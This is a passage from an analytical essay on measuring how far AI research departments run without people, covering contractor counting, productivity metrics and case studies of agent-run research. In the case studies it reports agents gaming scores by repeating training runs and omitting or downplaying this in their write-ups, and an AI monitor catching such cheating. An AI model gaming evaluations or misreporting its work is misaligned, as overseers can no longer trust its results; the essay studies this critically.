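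Buying trainers is very different from doing research, but a laboratory could hide people in much the same way, for instance by paying technicians abroad to rescue failed experiments overnight. Outsiders would see only steady results. Nate's customers couldn't tell whether software or a person had completed a purchase, and most of its employees allegedly didn't know either. If the allegations are true, the removal test would have exposed the hidden work within a day, because purchases would have stopped when the contractors went home. A company that wants people to believe in its zero-human department should therefore expect to show them its payments to suppliers and its system login records, as well as a staff list.

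### Why the power station doesn't count

An obvious objection to counting contractors is that the counting never ends. If the people who label the data count, then perhaps the people who run the power station should too, since the agents would stop without electricity. The same reasoning would include the farmers who feed the power station's engineers and the miners who dig up the minerals for the computer chips. On this view, every department has people in it, and the claim about 2036 is false unless AI can run the whole economy without human labour. A sceptic could use this argument to reject any example. An enthusiast could answer that any stopping point is arbitrary and that the payroll is at least a clear one.

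Counting only the roles that a conventional research department would count as its own avoids both problems. A human laboratory uses electricity too, but nobody lists the power station's engineers among its researchers, so they don't count against a department of agents. A human laboratory does include the person who chooses its projects, so that role still counts if the company moves the person to a strategy office or replaces her with a consultant. A sceptic who wants to count miners has to count them for the human laboratory as well, and we then learn very little about research by comparing the two.

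The rule settles most cases. A technician who looks after one laboratory's specialised instruments counts as part of the department, and the OECD lists repairing research equipment among technicians' tasks. A company's own committee for approving experiments also counts, whatever the company calls it. A repair worker who changes a power supply in a shared data centre does not. Journal referees and government drug regulators are also excluded, because departments staffed by people don't count them either.

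The people whom researchers study aren't counted as research staff either. The OECD excludes volunteers in clinical trials, even though the trials couldn't happen without them. Members of the public who press a button to rate a chatbot's answer seem to be in a similar position, because they provide evidence about the model without working on the research.

The rule is less precise than it sounds because conventional departments differ. Some run their own computers, for example, while others rent them. The fair comparison is with a human department that has the same arrangement. If the laboratory in the example had rented its computing from a large shared provider in both years, its staff would have fallen from 96 in 2030 to 36 in 2036, a drop of 62.5%, which is close to the original answer.

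### Bought-in data

Data is the hardest case because conventional departments get it in so many ways. A historian who buys a book doesn't add its author to the department, and an AI laboratory that licenses a newspaper archive doesn't add the journalists. But if a sociologist hires interviewers for a new study, most people would say the interviewers are working on the research. Labelled data for AI can resemble either. A conventional laboratory might treat outside labelling as a purchase and leave the labellers off its staff list, and following that practice here would leave the 20 contractors out of the count.

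Whether people count as part of a department should depend on the work they do rather than on where they are customarily counted. For the social sciences, the OECD counts data collection as R&D only when it is done as part of a specific research project or for its benefit. A labour force survey that a government runs regularly doesn't qualify, even if researchers later use the results. For a department of agents, a similar test is whether people would have done the work if the department didn't exist. The journalists would have written their articles anyway, but the graders would not have compared two versions of an attention method without the department's instructions. Suppliers can sell both kinds of data. Foody describes evaluations that Mercor builds around one customer's own work, and the company's website also offers "off-the-shelf data".

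This test leaves some cases open. For example, if three laboratories share the cost of one set of expert answers, it isn't clear how to divide the experts' hours among them. It would be equally reasonable to divide the hours by what each laboratory paid or by how much of the set each one used.

A department could also buy a large stock of human grades in 2034 and use it until the end of 2036. No person would work for the department during that period, so it could meet the one-year minimum while depending on labour that it couldn't replace. Human departments also use old data, so the stock shouldn't automatically disqualify it. The test is whether agents could produce new grades, or do without them, once the old ones were no longer useful. One year may be too short to find out.

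An agent might also buy labels from a supplier that claims to produce them automatically but actually uses people, as Nate allegedly did. The department's records would then show no human work, and its agents might sincerely report that there was none. The hours those people worked would still count, even though nobody outside the supplier would know about them.

For the example laboratory, these uncertainties change the percentage but not the conclusion. Without the labellers in either year, the number of people falls from 80 to 20, or 75%. Without the computer staff as well, it falls from 76 to 16, or 79%. A conventional department would count all 16 of the remaining people, who direct, approve, review and repair.

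Buying data from people outside a department could determine whether it counts as zero-human only if everyone else had gone. If those people graded the department's own results, they would be reviewing its work, and it would not be zero-human. If they only supplied raw material, such as contracts with the important clauses marked, reasonable people could disagree about whether the department was zero-human.

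## Productivity figures that leave out human work

AI companies rarely publish how many hours people spend on their research. They more often publish things that are easier to count, such as how much code AI writes, how long agents work, and how much of the research AI leads. These figures mostly measure what the agents do, and all of them could rise while a laboratory's staff worked as hard as ever. They need some adjustment before they can help show whether the laboratory needs fewer people.

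### The share of code that AI writes

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its main software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues report that the share was over 90% by November. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of 50% for new code at Google.

AI's share of code can rise without saving anyone any work. In an extreme case, a team might keep writing 1,000 lines a week by hand and set up agents that write another 9,000, which would bring AI's share to 90% without reducing how much the people write. Chan and colleagues also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI, which would save them real work. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart without knowing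 how much code people still write, and companies seldom publish that.

The share also counts all code as equally useful, so a long program counts for more than a short one that does the same job. Someone also has to decide what the code should do, and someone or something has to check it. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which the company describes as an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one stage of a process helps only as far as the other stages allow. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and agents made it instant, the project would still take 60% as long as before, and longer if the extra code needed extra checking.

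Software companies also count pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval) per developer. When agents submit the pull requests but the company divides by the number of human developers, the result reflects the agents' activity far more than the developers' productivity. An agent that splits one change into five small pull requests adds five to the count instead of one. At OpenAI, code per active contributor has grown several-fold since before 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Agent use has grown even faster, with output for the typical research employee up 124-fold since December. OpenAI warns that the amount of code is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

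### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to showing how people and AI divide the work. It uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5, and Anthropic calls the index a prototype. Mint reports that the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, to build it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The share of work at AL4, where Claude leads, rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which puts roughly two-thirds at AL3. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

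People can still choose the goal of research that an AI "leads". Pistillo and colleagues interpret AL4 as meaning that people choose the goal but plausibly no longer have to make the detailed decisions on the way to it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes more than a quarter of the company's research as driven by Claude, which might be misread as meaning that Claude decides what to research.

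An index built from work records probably gives too little weight to work that leaves few records. If two researchers agree over lunch to drop a project, Slack may contain one line about it or nothing, while an agent that edits code leaves thousands of entries. The ratings could also be wrong. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that measurements like these lack a standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. A model might credit Claude with leading a task that an engineer had quietly repaired. The rise since February is only meaningful if the models applied the scale the same way in both months.

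The zero at AL5 matters more to the claim about 2036 than the 26% does, because people still supervise and approve the work at AL4. If Anthropic moved all its research to AL4 next year, it would probably need far fewer hours from people. That would be a major change, but the research would still need people.

The growth at AL4 can't simply be extended to AL5 either. Moving from AL3 to AL4 mostly requires agents to do more of each task. Reaching AL5 also requires them to notice what needs doing, and requires the company to stop approving the result. There is no AL5 work so far from which to project a trend.

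A company could automate every task on Epoch AI's list, scoring 100% at AL5, and still have a committee of people who decide how closely to monitor its agents. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the list includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not safety-critical decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

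### 5.7 agent workdays for each human one

OpenAI compares how long its agents and its staff work, counting eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday. Until June 2026, the agents in its research organisation worked less in total than the people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November.

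To turn the ratio into a share of labour, we need to know how much an agent workday is worth. If there are *r* agent workdays per human workday, and each is worth a fraction *w* of a human one, people supply 1/(1 + *wr*) of the labour. With *r* at 5.7, people supply 15% of the labour if an agent workday is worth as much as a human one, and 64% if it is worth a tenth as much. The table shows how this share varies with *w*, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

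| Value of an agent workday | People's share of labour at 3.1 (August) | People's share of labour at 5.7 (November) |
|---|---|---|
| One human workday | 24% | 15% |
| Half | 39% | 26% |
| A tenth | 76% | 64% |
| A hundredth | 97% | 95% |

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* describes a survey that gives a very rough idea of how much coding agents contribute. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means that six people with agents get as much done as ten without them.

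If the six could use all the agents that a team of ten normally runs, they would have 57 agent workdays a day to replace four people, so each agent workday would be worth about 0.07 human workdays. If each person could run only the usual number of agents, the six would have 34 agent workdays, each worth about 0.12 human workdays. On these estimates, people would supply between 60% and 71% of the labour in a full team. Counting an agent workday as about a tenth of a human workday may therefore not be far off, at least according to the people who use the agents.

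One hypothetical question is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's size and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. OpenAI's researchers may also value colleagues for reasons other than the hours they work.

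No single weight fits all the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that an agent may also appear to finish a task but leave mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An agent workday that leaves such mistakes could have a negative value.

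The count of human work is incomplete too. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Even this broad definition would leave out contractors and anyone who helps from another department. If those people added a fifth to the human hours, the ratio would fall from 5.7 to 4.75, and people's share, taken at face value, would rise from 15% to 17%. OpenAI's figures also cover most but not all of its agents' work, which causes a smaller error in the other direction.

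One very large project can also distort the ratio. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. If all the agents worked throughout, that was 110,000 eight-hour workdays. In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 researchers, who work about 20,000 days a month, this project would add 5.5 to the month's ratio. Pistillo and colleagues expect any ratio between humans and AI to be inflated from now on, and consider it a poor guide to how much control people have handed over.

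Even a very high ratio doesn't mean that people contribute nothing. If an agent workday counts as a tenth of a human one, 990 agent workdays for every human workday would bring the human share down to 1%. OpenAI could reach that share by adding agents, without anyone leaving. Human effort has even grown in some areas. The documented working time that OpenAI's researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly because the company hired more people.

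### The same share, with and without people

We can't infer from either the 15% or the 64% figure what would happen if the people left. Two departments could both have 5.7 agent workdays for every human one. In the first, the people might write the same kind of code as the agents, equally well. If they left, the department would lose about 15% of its output, so *k* in the removal test would be about 0.85. In the second, the people might spend their time looking at results and choosing the next experiments. If they left, the agents would finish the current batch and then have nothing to do, and *k* would fall towards zero within weeks.

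Real laboratories probably fall between the two, and some evidence suggests that Anthropic is nearer the second. Raj reported that in August it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. But Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time "idly waiting for human input". If nobody replied, those sessions would keep waiting unless someone had told the agents to continue without an answer.

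A large human share of the work can also be misleading. A company might require people to check every result even though its agents rarely made mistakes. The checkers would do much of the work, but the department could manage without most of them.

### More activity than results

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Some of the extra code probably went into repairs, tests and abandoned attempts. Downloads didn't rise to match the releases, which suggests that the additional releases were less useful to other people than the earlier ones. If a laboratory published only its coding activity, readers might think that each person now did the work of nearly three.

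There is a similar gap at OpenAI. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the agents' working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. By mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. The article also reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

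The comparison is rough, since the two versions of the index may differ and the periods overlap. Agents have also done most of their extra work since June, so they have had little time to affect a yearly average. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but adds that its supply of computing power has grown significantly since 2025. That growth would allow more experiments even if the agents didn't help.

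Companies' estimates of their own staff's productivity have the same problem. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a claim that Claude Mythos Preview had this effect. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which implies a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood thinks that making researchers' work five times faster would be enough. If that is right, a genuine fourfold gain would already have come close to doubling the pace of AI progress. Redwood sees this as a reason to doubt that staff had become four times as productive in the ordinary sense.

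### When outsourcing looks like productivity

Economists know a version of this problem from manufacturing. Suppose a factory has 100 workers and makes 1,000 machines a month, or 10 per worker. It then replaces 20 of them with temporary agency workers who do the same work. Output per employee rises 25%, to 12.5 machines, although each machine still takes as much human work as before.

In *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* (2011), the economist Susan Houseman and three colleagues studied one such shift, American manufacturers' switch to cheaper foreign suppliers. Official price statistics largely missed the savings, so when a manufacturer paid less for the same parts, it appeared to be using fewer parts to make the same output. They estimated that this overstated annual growth in manufacturing productivity by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between 1997 and 2007, and annual growth in the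 sector's real value added (its output minus the inputs it buys) by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

An AI laboratory makes the same mistake if it divides its results by the number of its own staff and leaves out the experts it pays through suppliers. The error could be much larger than in manufacturing, because a laboratory could transfer most of its remaining people to suppliers in a year or two. The laboratory that went from 100 workers to 40 but reported zero is an extreme example, because its output per employee could not be calculated.

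Measures based on spending can mislead even when they include contractors. If a laboratory replaces experts who charge $100 an hour with equally good ones who charge $50, its labour bill halves while the hours stay the same. Someone who saw only the accounts might think agents had taken over half the work.

### Measures that would include the people

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research and its effects. Four of them would show much of the human work that the published figures leave out, although each has weaknesses.

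Of the four, **researcher time** is probably the most useful for judging whether people are still needed. Software would track what researchers do on their screens and sort it into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing agents' output. This would show whether someone who no longer writes code has spare time or now spends the day on review. Percentages alone wouldn't be enough, because review can grow from 10% to 60% of a researcher's week without changing the amount of human labour. To calculate attributed human hours, a company would have to convert the percentages into hours and collect the same data from managers and contractors. The software would also miss the time people spend thinking away from their desks, when they may make some of their most important choices.

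**Capital share** is the cost of computing for R&D as a percentage of all R&D spending. It should rise as machines replace people. Payments to outside experts count towards the total, so a company can't hide labour by buying it from a supplier. However, the share can also rise for unrelated reasons. A laboratory that spends $800 million on computing and $200 million on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If it pays for an additional $1 billion training run, the share rises to 90%, even though its staff do the same work as before.

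Chan and colleagues also mention a broader measure of how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This would include the power station again, so it suits Cotra's idea of self-sufficient AI better than it suits a single department.

**Permission lists** record which actions agents may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs or releasing models, and what human approval each one needs. They are the most direct of the four measures of authorisation. A single entry can show that a department isn't a zero-human department, for example if a large training run needs a person's signature. A list that requires no signatures is weaker evidence, because practice can differ from the written rules. An agent allowed to start a training run by itself might still ask an engineer first. Approval can also be a formality, in which case the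 list overstates people's influence.

Headcount is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to manipulate. Chan and colleagues suggest counting researchers separately for each team and leaving out business, operational, marketing and legal staff. That works only if people stay in their teams, because anyone the company moves to a business strategy office drops out of the count.

Headcount can also hide real automation, since a laboratory might still be hiring shortly before it stops needing anyone. As agents improve, each person may become more valuable because there is more work to direct and check. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that the number of researchers could stay high or even grow as long as some activities still depend on people.

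Together, these measures would give a much better picture than the share of code, but they would be least sensitive when automation is nearly complete. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate most tasks and still depend on people for one activity, such as high-level direction. Automating that activity could speed up research dramatically but barely change the measures. For example, if attributed human hours fell from 180,000 a year to 20, the reduction would be about 99.99%, and removing the last 20 hours would add only about 0.01 percentage points. Yet if a person spends those 20 hours choosing the projects, the department still has someone working in it until they are removed.

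Companies would also collect most of this data themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a company that sells AI agents has a reason to overstate it. Independent auditors could check for both if they had access to payroll, supplier and computing records.

### Why the trend is probably real

The strongest evidence that AI is changing research comes from an outside assessment. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, looked at test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for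 about 80% of the speed-up in October, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

This is much better evidence than a count of agents because it starts from what the models can do and works back to the cause. However, Pistillo and colleagues, who call it the most extensive independent assessment so far, note that the published version withholds most of the decisive evidence. METR also found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". A department could therefore double its pace and still stall without its staff.

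OpenAI's success rates support the same conclusion. From March to October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. These figures count finished work instead of lines of code or hours of running time. OpenAI warns that they also depend on which tasks its staff hand over, which may have changed as the models improved. But if staff gave harder tasks to the better models, the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

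At least one of OpenAI's measures shows human work disappearing. Researchers are posting fewer technical questions this year on an internal channel where other teams answer them. To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. Attendance has also fallen at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with their experiments. One team has stopped holding them and now spends the time on other improvements to OpenAI's systems.

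## Research projects run by AI systems, and what people still did in them

OpenAI's researchers may be asking each other fewer questions, but that doesn't show how far the agents would get without the researchers. Projects in which people deliberately left as much as possible to AI are more informative, because we can list what people did before, during and after the agents' work.

These projects aren't a fair sample. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes and so are hard to generalise from. People also picked the problems, often because the problems suited a test. Even so, the machine learning projects show fairly clearly that agents did best where people had done the most to define success in advance.

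### Repairing known faults in AI models

The most successful case comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to work on ten common faults in language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs or lying under pressure. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. They posted their results on a shared forum, where the others could read them and build on the code.

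The score was stricter than a simple average. For each of three to five tests, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which for three tests means multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would average 33% but score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing the model's behaviour on one test and ignoring the others.

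The agents raised the score for all ten faults. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on an extra test the agents never saw, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

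People contributed at three stages:

- Before the runs, the researchers picked the ten faults, chose and validated the tests, limited the computing power for each attempt, and banned shortcuts such as copying answers from a stronger model.
- During the runs, they left the routine checks to AI. One monitor read each program and rejected any that broke the rules, while another compared the program with the agent's own description of it.
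- Afterwards, they tried the best methods on larger models and in simulated conversations, and studied what the agents had done.

For 48 hours, the research ran almost without people, and much of the review was automated too. An AI monitor searched the records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance.

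Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own approach in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. This is some evidence that agents can choose a research direction for a problem that people have defined. It doesn't show that they can find a problem themselves, since every run started with a named fault and tests for it.

The tests people provided would be harder to replace than their suggestions. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no tests, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother, and agents would then have nothing to aim at. Existing tests also need regular revision as models improve. The team envisages people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. This arrangement is attractive because an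 agent used about $4 of AI services an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

Another experiment was closer to a company's normal work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet's best solution raised the early version's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. People had narrowed the job by letting the agent create data but not invent training methods, and the score covered only the same ten faults.

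Other tests suggest that this success depended on the kind of problem. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five tasks taken from published papers, with three attempts at each. The agent beat the methods it started with in only one of the 15 attempts, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. But in that attempt it also beat the human solution, which came from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the success rate is probably out of date.

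### Looking for a new method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, is also scored, but agents have to discover a training method as good as one that people recently invented, so improving a model with known techniques isn't enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test's first results, published in October. The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

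GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and a strong existing method to beat. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. Its share dropped to 15% after Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded the parts that fell outside the task. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help.

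Both agents gave a misleading account of what they had done. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. The human work was therefore concentrated at the beginning and the end:

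- Before the test, Epoch AI chose the research problem, the method to beat and the measures of success, and supplied the computing time.
- During the test, the agents had to do the whole project themselves, from the first idea to the decision to stop.
- Afterwards, people checked every result, removed the gains from repeated runs, and compared the agents' methods with earlier work.

The repeated runs are the same trick that the monitor caught in Chen and colleagues' project. So people may not always have to do this kind of review themselves, if someone has anticipated the trick and built a check for it. Without any check, a department might have used Fable 5's useless method for its next model and then based more research on it.

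Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, though it didn't mention SDPO in its account. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. No model matched the original paper's score, not even Fable 5 when it was given the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble both coming up with an idea and making it work.

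### Open questions

Many research questions have no score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions with what they call shadow evaluations. For each, they gave an agent the main question from a paper that wasn't yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if it were a conference submission. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data has changed.

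Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of AI services, additional computing time and full web access. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The literature reviews impressed them, and each found something of minor interest in the results. But they thought the experiments were poorly motivated and the writing was very hard to follow.

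The agents could do the engineering needed to get experiments running. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one agent repaired a group of rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. This result doesn't contradict InnovationEval, because getting experiments to run is easier than the careful adjustment needed to match SDPO.

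The two agents failed mostly because they gave up on good ideas too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both started with ambitious hypotheses similar to those in the original research, rejected them after small experiments on weak data, and ended with negative results that didn't support much of a conclusion. Neither spent half of its budget for AI services.

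An AI reviewer examined the agents' drafts in about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they needed better experiments or a different approach. In a department without people, even an accurate reviewer would be of little use if the researchers didn't change course.

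The list of what people did is longer here than in the other machine learning cases:

- Before the runs, the original authors wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. The organisers set up the software and the accounts.
- During the runs, the organisers repaired a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for clearer papers.
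- Afterwards, the original authors graded the papers. The organisers also spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

The agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer considered too weak, along with the next steps they would take if they had more time. A person then directed the research in a small way by granting an extension. In a department without people, an agent would have to decide whether more time would be useful or wasted.

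This evidence comes from only two papers, and their graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders might also have preferred their own approaches. But both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have been enough for rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and found nearly all the same failures, so the result probably isn't specific to one model.

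Blind review avoids the graders' bias, but the results still depend on which papers people submit and where. The AI Scientist, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In 2025, reviewers for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR scored three of its papers, one of them above the acceptance threshold. Its developers withdrew that paper, as agreed beforehand. People had chosen the workshop and filtered the system's output before submission, so the success rate for everything it produced must be lower than one in three, unless the discarded papers were just as good.

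- Before the runs, people built the system and chose the workshop whose topic the papers had to fit.
- During the runs, the system carried out the experiments and wrote the papers.
- Afterwards, people selected the three papers to submit, and volunteers reviewed them.

One acceptance is also weak evidence because reviewing is noisy. If each paper had a one-in-four chance of acceptance, at least one of three would get in 58% of the time (1 minus 0.75 cubed). Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. An AI system that can write papers cheaply can benefit from this randomness by submitting many.

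### Company tasks and a famous mathematics problem

Inside AI companies, agents usually work on pieces of research smaller than a whole paper. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. People had also chosen and assigned each task, and still had to deal with the failures. In October, the agents completed 35% of such tasks on their own.

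The first number is a share of successful tasks, while the second is a share of all tasks. If agents succeeded at 70% of tasks and needed help with half of those, they would complete 35% of all tasks on their own. The second number is more relevant to a department without people, since nobody would be there to help or to take over a failed task. The agents could fail at first, but they would have to notice the failure and try something else, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly.

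Mathematics suits agents better because a problem can be open for decades and still be precisely defined. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is roughly the question of whether a smooth fluid flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the equations that describe it can break down. The agents didn't have to decide whether this question was worth asking, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, had put it on a list of seven problems in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize, and OpenAI chose to spend 88 hours of computing on it.

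The other large human role is checking the proof. The institute awards its prize only when a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so no proof from 2026 can qualify before late 2028. Software that verifies each logical step could find errors much sooner, but a person would still want to confirm that the statement it had verified was the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's run is therefore better evidence that agents can work on a very hard problem for several days than that they can run a mathematics department.

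### Physical laboratories

Laboratories that handle materials also need physical work that software agents can't do by themselves, such as refilling bottles and freeing jammed machines. This work takes skill, but it is different from deciding what an experiment means. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a paper on biological security, uses this distinction to define an automated laboratory as one where people mainly support the machines' procedures and maintain the equipment, and don't make independent decisions about experiments. A laboratory with a large staff can meet this definition, and the people who operate it are still responsible for safety.

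AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, comes close to the definition. Its agents search the literature, choose chemicals, plan the procedure, write code for the instruments and analyse the results. The Japanese translator and writer 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the system coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument to store digital data in DNA and read it back. It carried out 11,382 operations and recovered the data without errors.

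- Before the experiment, people prepared the equipment, described each instrument in a form the agents could use, and chose data storage as the task.
- During the experiment, the agents planned and adjusted the work, while people were responsible for restocking supplies and maintaining the machines.
- Afterwards, the research team reported the result, which *Nature* published in November.

中村 notes that AutoDNA has been demonstrated only on prepared equipment and in specific experiments. Its run is strong evidence that agents can coordinate a long physical process, but weaker evidence that they can discover something, because storing data in DNA and reading it back was already an established research technique. The design is older than AutoDNA's publication date suggests. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented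 the laboratory in July of last year.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making the protein without living cells, a process that *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes as difficult to optimise because each reaction has so many components. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost by about 40% compared with an earlier result from a Stanford laboratory.

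- Before the experiments, people chose the process and made lower cost one of the goals.
- During the experiments, the team gave the model access to new chemicals, and it tried to fit as many as possible into its mixtures.
- Afterwards, people compared the cost with Stanford's.

This is a useful result, and two months is much longer than any of the machine learning projects lasted. But it is the same kind of success as Chen and colleagues', because the agent had a number to improve and could try thousands of variations.

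A robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden also helps to choose the questions. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the system uses language models and automated reasoning to study baker's yeast. It draws on extensive knowledge of the organism, identifies biological questions, recommends experiments to answer them, evaluates the results and updates its knowledge. Its developers describe the findings as new discoveries.

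- Before the experiments, the researchers chose yeast, assembled the knowledge about it, and updated an older robot called Eve for the work.
- During the experiments, the system proposed and evaluated tests in a continuous loop.
- Afterwards, people put the results in a wider context and published them.

Ross King, the senior researcher, says people are still important for setting priorities, developing research programmes and ensuring the work follows ethical rules. He and a colleague say the present aim is to automate the more routine parts of forming hypotheses and designing experiments. King has built robot scientists for many years and has little reason to undersell them, so these statements are fairly good evidence that the system isn't ready to run a laboratory.

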